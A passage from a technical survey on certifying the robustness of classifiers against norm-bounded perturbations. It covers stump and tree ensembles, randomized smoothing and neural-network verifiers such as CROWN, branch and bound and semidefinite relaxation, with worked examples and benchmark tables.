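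On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attacks. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words at a fixed cost, and 477 when the cost was per letter. A second filter, designed to account for these attacks, missed 93 and 94 respectively, but Dalvi and colleagues assumed that it had access to the spammer's costs and strategy.

### Stumps on the same feature merge into one step function

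An ensemble of decision stumps adds up the outputs of many one-threshold rules. Several stumps often test the same feature, so their outputs are not independent. Suppose stump A has its threshold at 3 and stump B has its threshold at 5:

| Feature value | Below 3 | From 3 to below 5 | 5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump A | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stump B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

For an input at 4, the lowest output of A is −1 and the lowest output of B is −2, but no value of the feature produces both. The lowest sum the attacker can reach is −0.5, whereas adding the two worst cases gives −3. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the thresholds on each feature and merge its stumps into a single step function, as in the last row. The merged ensemble has one term per feature, and the lowest value of each term within a given distance is its lowest step in that range.

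Under ℓ∞ and ℓ0 the merged ensemble is easy to verify exactly. For ℓ∞ the verifier adds up the lowest value each step function takes within the allowed perturbation. For ℓ0 the attacker may move a feature any distance, so the worst case for that feature is the lowest value of its step function. The verifier then sorts the features by their losses, as before, and the whole check takes $O(T + d\log d)$ time for $T$ stumps and $d$ features.

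Wang and colleagues prove that exact ℓp verification is NP-complete for every finite $p$ above 0, even for stumps. Their proof turns any knapsack problem into a stump ensemble. In the knapsack problem, there are $T$ items with weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$. Each item becomes one feature and one stump. The stump contributes $D/T$ at the original input, and its output drops by $v_i$ once the feature has moved by $w_i^{1/p}$. The attacker has an ℓp budget of $C^{1/p}$.

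The original score is $D$. Crossing the threshold for item $i$ uses $w_i$ of the total capacity $C$, and crossing a set $S$ of thresholds lowers the score to $D - \sum_{i \in S} v_i$. The attacker can bring the score to zero or below exactly when some set of items has total weight at most $C$ and total value at least $D$. For the three items used earlier (weights 4, 3 and 2, values 9, 6 and 4, capacity 5), the attacker can break the ensemble by changing items B and C if $D = 10$, but the ensemble is robust if $D = 11$, with a worst-case score of 1.

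The printed proof is imprecise about scores of exactly zero and features exactly at a threshold. Both problems are fixed if the drop happens at the threshold and a score of zero counts as a failure. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether an attack exists. A successful attack can be checked quickly, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof of robustness that works for every ensemble.

### The table against an exact solver

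Wang and colleagues compared their table with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. That method gives exact answers but can take exponential time. The models were ensembles of 20 stumps, trained for ℓ∞ robustness and verified under ℓ1. Two of the datasets hold medical records, and the others are two-class problems made from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

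| Dataset | Exact verified error | Exact time per input | Table verified error | Table time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10.94% | 30 ms | 10.94% | 0.25 ms |
| Diabetes | 35.06% | 17 ms | 35.06% | 0.4 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 10.45% | 105 ms | 10.55% | 1.3 ms |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 3.30% | 110 ms | 3.35% | 1.3 ms |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 9.64% | 99 ms | 9.69% | 1.2 ms |

The reported speedups range from 40 to 120 times, with very little loss of precision. On the digit images, the two methods differed on about one in 2,000.

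These models are small, and a tenth of a second per input is not slow. The speedup matters most when a program has to verify the same inputs thousands of times, as in training.

The same ensembles did much worse on the exact ℓ0 test. Verified error was 26.43% on MNIST 2 vs 6 with one pixel changed, and 95.62% on breast cancer and 100% on diabetes with one feature changed. Because the ℓ0 method is complete, it doesn't count any robust inputs as failures.

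### Training with the table

Certified training chooses a model's parameters to improve the certified bound. Wang and colleagues add one stump at a time. They use the table for the other features to write the bound as a function of the new stump's outputs.

The training objective is an exponential loss on the bound, summed over the training set. It penalises examples with low certified margins most heavily and is convex in the stump's two output parameters, so an algorithm can improve them in turn without getting stuck in a poor local optimum. The algorithm repeats this for every candidate split and keeps the best. The budget has to grow gradually during training, because a large budget at the start lets the first few stumps use up too much of it.

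The next table gives the verified error under ℓ1 followed by the ordinary test error, for three ways of training an ensemble. The breast cancer models had 20 stumps and the others had 40.

| Dataset and ℓ1 budget | Standard training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1.0 | 95.62% / 0.73% | 99.27% / 4.37% | 35.77% / 1.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes, 0.5 | 87.5% / 5.05% | 57.05% / 9.25% | 32.20% / 12.40% |
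| MNIST 1 vs 5, 1.0 | 66.01% / 0.59% | 17.46% / 1.33% | 16.23% / 4.49% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6, 1.0 | 99.49% / 2.81% | 44.22% / 3.91% | 33.46% / 7.73% |

Wang and colleagues computed these verified errors with the exact solver, so the differences come from the models, not loose bounds. The gain is very large on breast cancer, where ℓ∞ training did not help. On MNIST 1 vs 5 it is only 1.23 percentage points, and the ordinary error more than triples. At the smaller budget of 0.3, ℓ1 training reduced verified error on MNIST 2 vs 6 only from 9.64% to 8.24%.

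### Putting the outputs on a grid instead of the budget

Merged stumps also let us certify a randomly smoothed model without sampling. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and returns the class the underlying model predicts most often. Let $p$ be the probability that the underlying model gives the correct class on a noisy input. If $p$ is above one half, general theorems convert it into a certified radius. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an ℓ2 radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal distribution function. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ gives an ℓ1 radius of $2\lambda(p - \tfrac12)$.

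For most models nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so it is estimated from roughly 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Horváth, Müller and colleagues compute $p$ exactly for stumps in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022). If the noise is independent across features, the outputs of the merged step functions are independent too, and the distribution of their sum can be computed in a table, one feature at a time.

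They first put every stump output on a grid, typically with 100 steps between 0 and 1. Let $Q_i(t)$ be the probability that the first $i$ step functions add up to $t$ steps. If function $i$ outputs $\Gamma_{ij}$ steps with probability $p_{ij}$, then

$$Q_i(t) = \sum_j p_{ij}\, Q_{i-1}(t - \Gamma_{ij}),$$

starting with all the probability at a sum of zero. This has the shape of the knapsack recursion, with a sum over the options where the knapsack takes the best one.

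For example, suppose a model has one stump on each of two features and predicts class 1 when their average output exceeds 0.5. Under the noise, the first stump outputs 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 otherwise. The second outputs 0.7 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 otherwise. The average exceeds 0.5 only when the first stump outputs 0.8, whatever the second outputs, so the probability of predicting class 1 is $p = 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9$. If the noise is Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.28.

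Outputs can be rounded up or down without making the certificate false, because the owner deploys the rounded model and the table describes that model exactly. A coarse grid can still reduce the model's accuracy. The grid limits an ensemble of 500 stumps to at most 50,001 possible sums, a number that could otherwise grow exponentially with the number of features.

Horváth and colleagues certified about 2,000 digit images with an ensemble of more than 500 stumps in roughly 1.2 seconds in total. On MNIST 1 vs 5, exact probabilities increased the average certified radius by 33.1% over sampling with 100,000 copies. They also compared their best models with those of Wang and colleagues:

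| Dataset, norm and radius | Certified accuracy, Wang and colleagues | Certified accuracy, Horváth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ℓ1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer, ℓ1, 1.0 | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6, ℓ1, 1.0 | 66.5% | 94.1% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6, ℓ2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |

The ℓ1 improvement comes from the models, which are larger, smoothed and trained differently. Horváth and colleagues present it as evidence of stronger certificates than the budget table provides, but the ℓ1 figures for the earlier models came from the exact solver, so no verifier could have certified more inputs for those models. The smoothing guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not help someone who has to verify an existing stump ensemble without modifying it.

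A similar table can count combinations instead of adding up probabilities. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses a counting version of the multiple-choice knapsack for generalised additive models, which sum one function per feature to get a score. When each feature takes values from a finite list of whole numbers, this counting method takes pseudo-polynomial time to answer questions used in explaining predictions.

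### Boosted trees with thresholds far apart

Deeper trees test several features, and different trees in an ensemble often test the same ones. Merging trees by feature no longer works, because the effect of one feature on a tree's output depends on the other features it tests. A knapsack that treats each tree separately can then fail in two ways.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that decide by majority vote. A feature has the value 11, and the attacker may move it by up to 2. The first tree errs if the feature falls to 10, and the second errs if it rises above 12. The attacker can fool either of these trees, but no value of the feature fools both, so the majority stays correct. A verifier that adds up each tree's separate worst case counts two wrong votes and raises a false alarm.

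The other failure is worse because it certifies a vulnerable input. Suppose a feature equals 11, and the first tree errs when it is 10.5 or below and the second when it is 10 or below. Lowering the feature by 1 makes both trees err, but a knapsack of separate attacks adds the two changes, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 1.5. With a budget of 1.2, it would miss the attack.

The large-spread condition rules out both failures. It requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the attacker's budget. The attacker can move a feature only within an interval of width $2k$, which contains thresholds from at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so they never conflict, and the total budget used is the sum of what each attack uses.

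In a majority vote, every fooled tree counts the same, so the attacker starts with the trees that need the smallest perturbations. The verifier sorts the trees by the perturbation each one needs, which takes $O(N + m \log m)$ time for $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total. Boosted trees add up real-valued scores, so fooling a tree that needs only a small perturbation may do little damage. Calzavara and colleagues handle boosted trees with the knapsack from the previous section, which takes at most one leaf from each tree. Under ℓ∞, the trees do not share a budget, so the verifier picks the most damaging reachable leaf of every tree, in time linear in $N$.

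For ℓ0, filling the table takes $O(m \cdot k \cdot 2^D)$ time, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree and $2^D$ is the most leaves a tree of that depth can have. With $m = 125$ trees of 32 leaves and $k = 3$ changeable features, that is about 12,000 basic steps. For other finite norms, the number of grid steps in $k^p$ replaces $k$.

Some ensembles are built so that their members do not interact. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who flips labels in the training data. Each member learns from its own part of the data, so a flip affects only one member. A multiple-choice knapsack then finds the fewest flips that change the ensemble's answer. The number of flips is a whole number no larger than the number of training examples, so the dynamic program needs no rounding and runs in polynomial time.

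### Keeping trees apart does not make the knapsack easy

Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification under ℓ1 stays NP-hard for large-spread ensembles. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the positive integers $s_1, \dots, s_m$ add up to exactly $G$. They build one stump per number, each on its own feature. Feature $i$ starts at $\zeta = 1/(m+1)$, and its stump outputs $s_i$ if the feature exceeds $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. The prediction flips when the stumps' total output reaches $G$, and the attacker's budget is also $G$.

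Crossing threshold $i$ uses just over $s_i - \zeta$ of the budget and gains $s_i$. A successful attack must gain at least $G$, and the budget limits its total gain to at most $G + m\zeta$, which is less than $G + 1$. Each $s_i$ is a whole number, so the total gain must be exactly $G$.

For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, $\zeta$ is 0.25. With $G = 9$, the attacker succeeds by crossing the thresholds at 3 and 6. With $G = 10$, the same pair gains only 9, and crossing those at 5 and 6 requires a total perturbation of just over 10.5, so the input is robust. No two stumps share a feature, so the only difficulty is dividing the budget among features. Replacing the numbers with their powers extends the proof to ℓ2 and other ℓp norms with whole-number p.

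The preprint also claims NP-hardness for ℓ0, but that argument fails. Its reduction uses a tree of depth $s_i$ for each number, so the size of the ensemble grows with the numbers' values rather than with how many digits they have. An ℓ0 budget also never needs to exceed the number of features, so filling the ℓ0 table takes polynomial time.

### What the training restriction costs

Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used program for training boosted trees, to produce large-spread models. In their version, once a tree uses a threshold, later trees may not use a nearby one on the same feature. Their verifier, CARVE-GBM, applies the knapsack to these models. They tested it on two image tasks (T-shirts against dresses, and MNIST 2 vs 6) and on Webspam, a dataset for detecting spam web pages.

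Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on the images. On Webspam it fell from 99% to 96% under ℓ0 and to between 96% and 97% under ℓ1, which means up to four times as many errors.

The large-spread models were often more robust as well. On MNIST 2 vs 6 with three changeable pixels, the large-spread model was robust on 96% of test images. The ordinary model was robust on somewhere between 23% and 65%, a wide range because the exact solver ran out of time on many images. One exception was the clothing images at an ℓ1 budget of 0.15, where the large-spread model scored 66% and the ordinary one 72%.

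The speed comparison used ordinary ensembles trained to the same size as the large-spread ones, with 500 inputs verified on each. On Webspam under ℓ0, the exact solver took 902 seconds on the ordinary model, while CARVE-GBM took 2 seconds on the large-spread one. Under ℓ1, the exact solver took 179 to 424 seconds and CARVE-GBM took 4 or 5. However, SILVA, a verifier for ℓ∞, finished one of the MNIST tests in 1 second, while CARVE-GBM took 13.

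The restriction also depends on the budget, which is chosen before training. A model trained for one budget meets the condition for smaller budgets under the same norm, but may need retraining for a larger one. Larger budgets also reduce the number of trees that can test the same feature. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 budget of 0.15 allows at most four trees to test the same pixel, and from a budget of 0.5 upwards no two trees can share one. Under ℓ0, no two trees can ever share a feature, because an attacker who changes it can move it across any threshold.

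### Tree ensembles without the restriction

For ordinary ensembles, a verifier has to determine which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. The inputs that satisfy every test on the way to a leaf form a box. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build a graph whose nodes are the leaves within the attacker's reach, and connect two leaves of different trees when their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, they all share a point. Under ℓ∞ the attacker's region is also a box, so the combinations of leaves that the attacker can produce are exactly the groups of mutually connected leaves with one leaf from each tree.

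Finding one harmful combination can be easy. *CERBO* (2026) uses the same kind of search for recourse, where the aim is to show someone a manageable change that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Its certifier goes through the trees in order, picks the best region still reachable in each, and narrows the box to fit that region. If the total over the chosen regions is positive, the box contains a change that works; otherwise, one may still exist.

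A robustness proof has to rule out every combination of leaves, one from each tree, that would change the prediction. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes at most on the order of $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$ steps, whichever is smaller. This is practical only with very few trees or very few features.

For larger models, the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the worst reachable combination of leaves in each group, and adds up the results. The worst cases in different groups may require conflicting changes to the input, so the sum is a valid but pessimistic bound. Merging groups tightens it. On a digit classifier with 200 trees, the method verified 78% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact solver.

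Wang and colleagues extended the method to other norms, where checking leaves in pairs is not enough. Suppose one leaf requires moving the first feature by 0.6 and another requires moving the second by 0.6. Their boxes overlap, and each leaf is reachable under an ℓ1 budget of 1.0, but reaching both requires a total change of 1.2. The extended method therefore measures the distance from the input to the intersection of the boxes in each combination of leaves. This accounts for the budget exactly within a group, but the method still allows each group the whole budget.

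On ensembles of 20 trees, with groups of three, the method's verified error matched the exact solver's on four of five datasets. On the fifth, MNIST 2 vs 6, it was 8.80%, compared with 8.60% for the exact solver. The speedup was 2 to 8 times, far less than for stumps. The method was still too slow for training, so there Wang and colleagues found each earlier tree's worst case separately and added them up. On the Fashion-MNIST shoes at an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, their five certified trees had a verified error of 65.18%, about twice that of the 40 certified stumps.

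## How are neural networks verified under norm-bounded perturbations, and why does the recursion not apply directly?

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU, which returns the total $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the sum comes before the nonlinear step, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so the score is not separable.

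### A network with two inputs

Consider a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, both originally 0, and two hidden neurons with totals

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

Its margin over a rival class is

$$m = 4.4 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Suppose the attacker can move each input by at most 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | ReLU($z_1$) | ReLU($z_2$) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
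| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Changing either input alone lowers the original margin of 4.4 by at most 1. A verifier that adds the two separate losses gets a worst-case margin of 2.4, but an attacker can reach 0.4 by raising both inputs. If the original margin were 3.4, the verifier would get 1.4 and wrongly certify an example whose margin the attacker can lower to −0.6.

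Processing the inputs in sequence can still miss the strongest attack. Suppose the attacker also has an ℓ1 budget of 2, and the table handles $x_2$ first. Lowering or raising $x_2$ by 1 leaves a budget of 1. Lowering it has already reduced the margin by 1, while raising it has done nothing, so the table keeps only the first option, even though the strongest attack starts with the second. The recursion works for separable scores because later choices depend on earlier ones only through the remaining budget. Here they also depend on how far each hidden total has moved.

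A table could record those totals too, but its size would grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With 250 neurons in the first layer and ten possible values for each total, it could have $10^{250}$ entries for every budget level.

### Why a finer grid cannot rescue the method

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the exact knapsack problem, but unlike knapsack it is also hard to approximate. For a separable score, a finer grid brings the certified radius as close to the true one as the user wants, in time polynomial in the number of steps. By contrast, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ of the true one for a ReLU network with $n$ neurons, where the $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

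Verifying a network can require solving a hard logic problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of networks built from instances of 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each input stands for one variable and can take any value from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 if the assignment satisfies every condition, and another is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 therefore solves the logic problem. Four of the thirteen tools in the competition solved all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables, so NP-completeness does not make every instance of this size impractical.

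### Interval propagation

The general method that needs the least computation calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The lower end of the range for a neuron's weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper end uses the opposite choices. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output.

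In the example, under an ℓ∞ budget of 1, $z_1$ lies in [−3, 1] and $z_2$ in [−2, 2]. The outputs therefore lie in [0, 1] and [0, 2], so the margin is at least 4.4 − 4 − 2 = −1.6. This bound is valid, but it is negative and so fails to certify the input. It treats the two neurons as independent, although the first reaches 1 only at (1, 1) and the second reaches 2 only at (1, −1).

Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, report that it takes computation proportional to $lw^2$ for a network with $l$ layers of $w$ neurons, about the same order as running the network. Its bounds usually get looser with depth, because it computes each layer's ranges from the previous layer's ranges without accounting for how the previous layer's values vary together.

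### Linear bounds and the dual norm

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a linear function of its input, and linear functions are separable. Linear bound propagation, the basis of a family of verifiers called CROWN, therefore finds a linear function that never exceeds the margin for any perturbation within the attacker's budget, and minimises that function instead of the margin.

The method starts from a range $[l, u]$ for each neuron's total. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU changes nothing, and if $u \le 0$, its output is always 0. Both kinds of neuron are already linear. An unstable neuron, whose range includes values on both sides of zero, has to be enclosed between two lines:

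$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. Weng and colleagues gave the lower line the same slope. The later α-CROWN adjusts each lower slope by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

The verifier works backwards from the margin. Where a neuron's coefficient is negative, it substitutes the upper line, since a larger output lowers the margin. Where the coefficient is positive, it substitutes the lower line. Repeating this for each layer gives a bound $g \cdot x + h$ in terms of the input. Its minimum over an ℓp ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input $x_0$ is

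$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} (g \cdot x + h) \;=\; g \cdot x_0 + h - \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The ℓq norm is called the dual of ℓp. Under an ℓ∞ bound, $q$ is 1, and the attacker moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction. Under an ℓ1 bound, $q$ is ∞, and the attacker uses the whole budget on the feature with the steepest slope. Under an ℓ2 bound, $q$ is also 2, and the attacker moves the input in the direction opposite to $g$.

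For the example, the two upper lines are $(z_1+3)/4$ and $(z_2+2)/2$. Substituting them gives

$$m \;\ge\; 4.4 - (z_1 + 3) - \tfrac12(z_2 + 2) \;=\; 1.4 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

The slopes are −1.5 and −0.5, so under an ℓ∞ budget of 1 the bound is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. This is 1 above the interval bound and 1 below the true value. All the remaining error comes from the second neuron. At (1, 1), its total is 0 and its ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line gives 1. Adjusting the lower slopes cannot help, because both coefficients are negative and the bound uses only upper lines.

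Linear bounds are also incomplete. In experiments by Weng and colleagues on small networks, the smallest adversarial change was two to three times the certified radius, though their method was more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. Li and colleagues state that the computation needed for linear bounds is proportional to $lw^3$. The extra computation keeps track of inputs that affect several neurons, as when the contributions of $x_2$ partly cancelled above.

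### Exact solvers

Mixed-integer programming removes the error by giving each unstable neuron a variable $a$ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For a neuron with total $z$ and output $h$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u a, \quad h \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$, so a solver that minimises the margin under these constraints for every neuron gets the exact answer. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow every $h$ up to the upper line used above. As with the fractional knapsack, this makes the problem easier to solve but the bound looser.

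Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead search for a consistent pattern of on and off neurons, using linear arithmetic to rule patterns out. Reluplex, an early example, handled the ReLUs as special rules and split a neuron into two cases only when it needed to. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in VNN-COMP 2026, also learns from contradictions so that it doesn't repeat failed combinations.

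Both approaches are complete, but $n$ unstable neurons can have $2^n$ patterns. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify one data point on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. VNN-COMP still uses ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks of that size. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

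### Branch and bound

The strongest general verifiers combine quick-to-compute linear bounds with case splitting. They first compute a bound for the whole problem. If it is negative and no attack succeeds, they choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one where its total is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The neuron is linear in each, so the bounds usually improve. The input is robust if every subproblem ends up with a positive bound, and not robust if the verifier finds an adversarial example.

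A single split is enough for the example:

- If $z_2 \le 0$, the second neuron outputs 0. The bound becomes $2.4 - x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.4.
- If $z_2 \ge 0$, the second neuron outputs $x_1 - x_2$. The bound becomes $2.4 - 2x_1$, which is also at least 0.4.

The bounds in both cases are positive, so the input is certified, and 0.4 is the exact worst case. Splitting the first neuron instead would have been worse. The bound is 2.4 when that neuron is off but remains −0.6 when it is on, and using the condition $z_1 \ge 0$ to narrow the range of $z_2$ raises the latter only to −0.1. Verifiers therefore put much effort into choosing which neuron to split.

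*Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a split may not tighten linear bounds directly, because the method bounds each neuron separately and ignores the condition that defines the case. The verifier β-CROWN includes this condition in the bound. Where $z \ge 0$, subtracting $\beta z$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ cannot raise the function being minimised, so the result is still a valid lower bound there. But a well-chosen $\beta$ can raise the minimum over the whole ball, and the verifier optimises $\beta$ together with the slopes.

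Once every unstable neuron has been split, only linear problems remain, so the method is complete if it solves them exactly. But the number of cases can double with each neuron split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers slow this growth by recomputing the ranges after each split. For networks with few inputs, verifiers can split the input region instead.

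### What a box throws away

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so each input can vary independently, whereas under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ0 the inputs share a budget. A verifier can enclose the allowed region in a box and remain sound, but the box also includes perturbations that use the full budget on every input at once.

The next table gives worst-case margins and lower bounds for the example, with a budget of 1 under each norm.

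| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | 0.4 | 2.57 | 3.4 |
| Linear bounds, neuron ranges computed for the actual norm | −0.6 | 1.78 | 3.4 |
| Linear bounds, neuron ranges from the box, final step with the dual norm | −0.6 | −0.18 | −0.1 |
| Box throughout | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Under ℓ1, the attacker can raise $x_1 + x_2$ by at most 1, so the first neuron never turns on. The range of $z_1$ computed with the dual-norm formula shows this, and the linear bound is then exact. The box allows both inputs to rise by 1, which would turn the neuron on even though no ℓ1 attack can. Applying the correct norm only at the end recovers little of the lost tightness. The figures for ℓ1 also hold for an ℓ0 attacker who can change one of the two inputs by up to 1.

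The box is a much looser approximation in higher dimensions. With $n$ inputs, its corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ from the original input, which is about 55 times the budget for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Their ℓ1 distance is $n\epsilon$. For an ℓ0 budget of a few pixels, the enclosing box allows every pixel to change at once.

Computing the ranges with the correct norm solves only part of the problem, because the ranges still form a box around the neurons' totals. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate this with the function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ over an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around zero. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, but they cannot both be 1. Ordinary linear bounding gives the lower bound $-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2) - 1$, whose minimum over the ball is about −1.71. Raising the constant to about −0.71 keeps the bound valid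 and gives a minimum of about −1.41, which is the function's true minimum.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite programming can represent this kind of coupling between neurons. It starts by writing the ReLU without cases. An output $h$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The products make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and collects these in a matrix. For an actual input and its neuron values, the matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition gives a convex problem that a solver can handle, but it also allows matrices that no actual input could produce. The bound is therefore sound but incomplete. The relaxation suits ℓ2 budgets because a sum of squares is linear in the entries of the matrix.

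The computation needed to solve the relaxation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues report that even the best solvers are impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Their method uses the relaxation only to derive a better constant for the linear bounds, as in the two-neuron example, and adds one parameter per layer.

The tests used the first 200 test images for each network. The table compares a small network for handwritten digits with a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Times are averages per image, except that the time for the Lipschitz bound covers the single calculation needed for the network.

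| Method | Digits, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | 54% | 72.5% |
| α-CROWN, no splitting | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| β-CROWN, with splitting | 36% (302 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| GCP-CROWN, splitting and extra constraints | 41% (173 s) | 6% (286 s) |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 29% (0.02 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
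| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow to run |

On the larger network, a simple Lipschitz bound certified far more images than branch and bound. Chiu and colleagues had trained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours this method, but SDP-CROWN still certified 16 percentage points more of the images than the Lipschitz bound. On the small network, branch and bound beat SDP-CROWN. The full relaxation nearly matched the upper bound there, but took about 18 minutes per image.

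### The state of general verifiers in 2026

Most robustness problems in VNN-COMP use boxes, so its results mainly show how well verifiers handle ℓ∞ attacks. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, including image classification, aircraft control and power grids. α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds and splitting described above, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

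Another entrant, SuperSimple, ran an attack and then α-CROWN without splitting, and produced 544 proofs. The difference from 1,982 overstates what splitting adds, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks had excluded the problems that simple linear bounds can solve.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these problems let the attacker change only one pixel. On residual networks (which have shortcuts between layers) with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200 problems for CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 for TinyImageNet, two harder image datasets. On two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 images robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Transformers multiply computed values together, which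 is harder to bound than a ReLU.

Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 images in the transformer benchmark, although it came tenth overall. False proofs are hard to detect on this benchmark because its designers removed the images for which they had found adversarial examples.

Ladner and colleagues also report results on complete test sets for six convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

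| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

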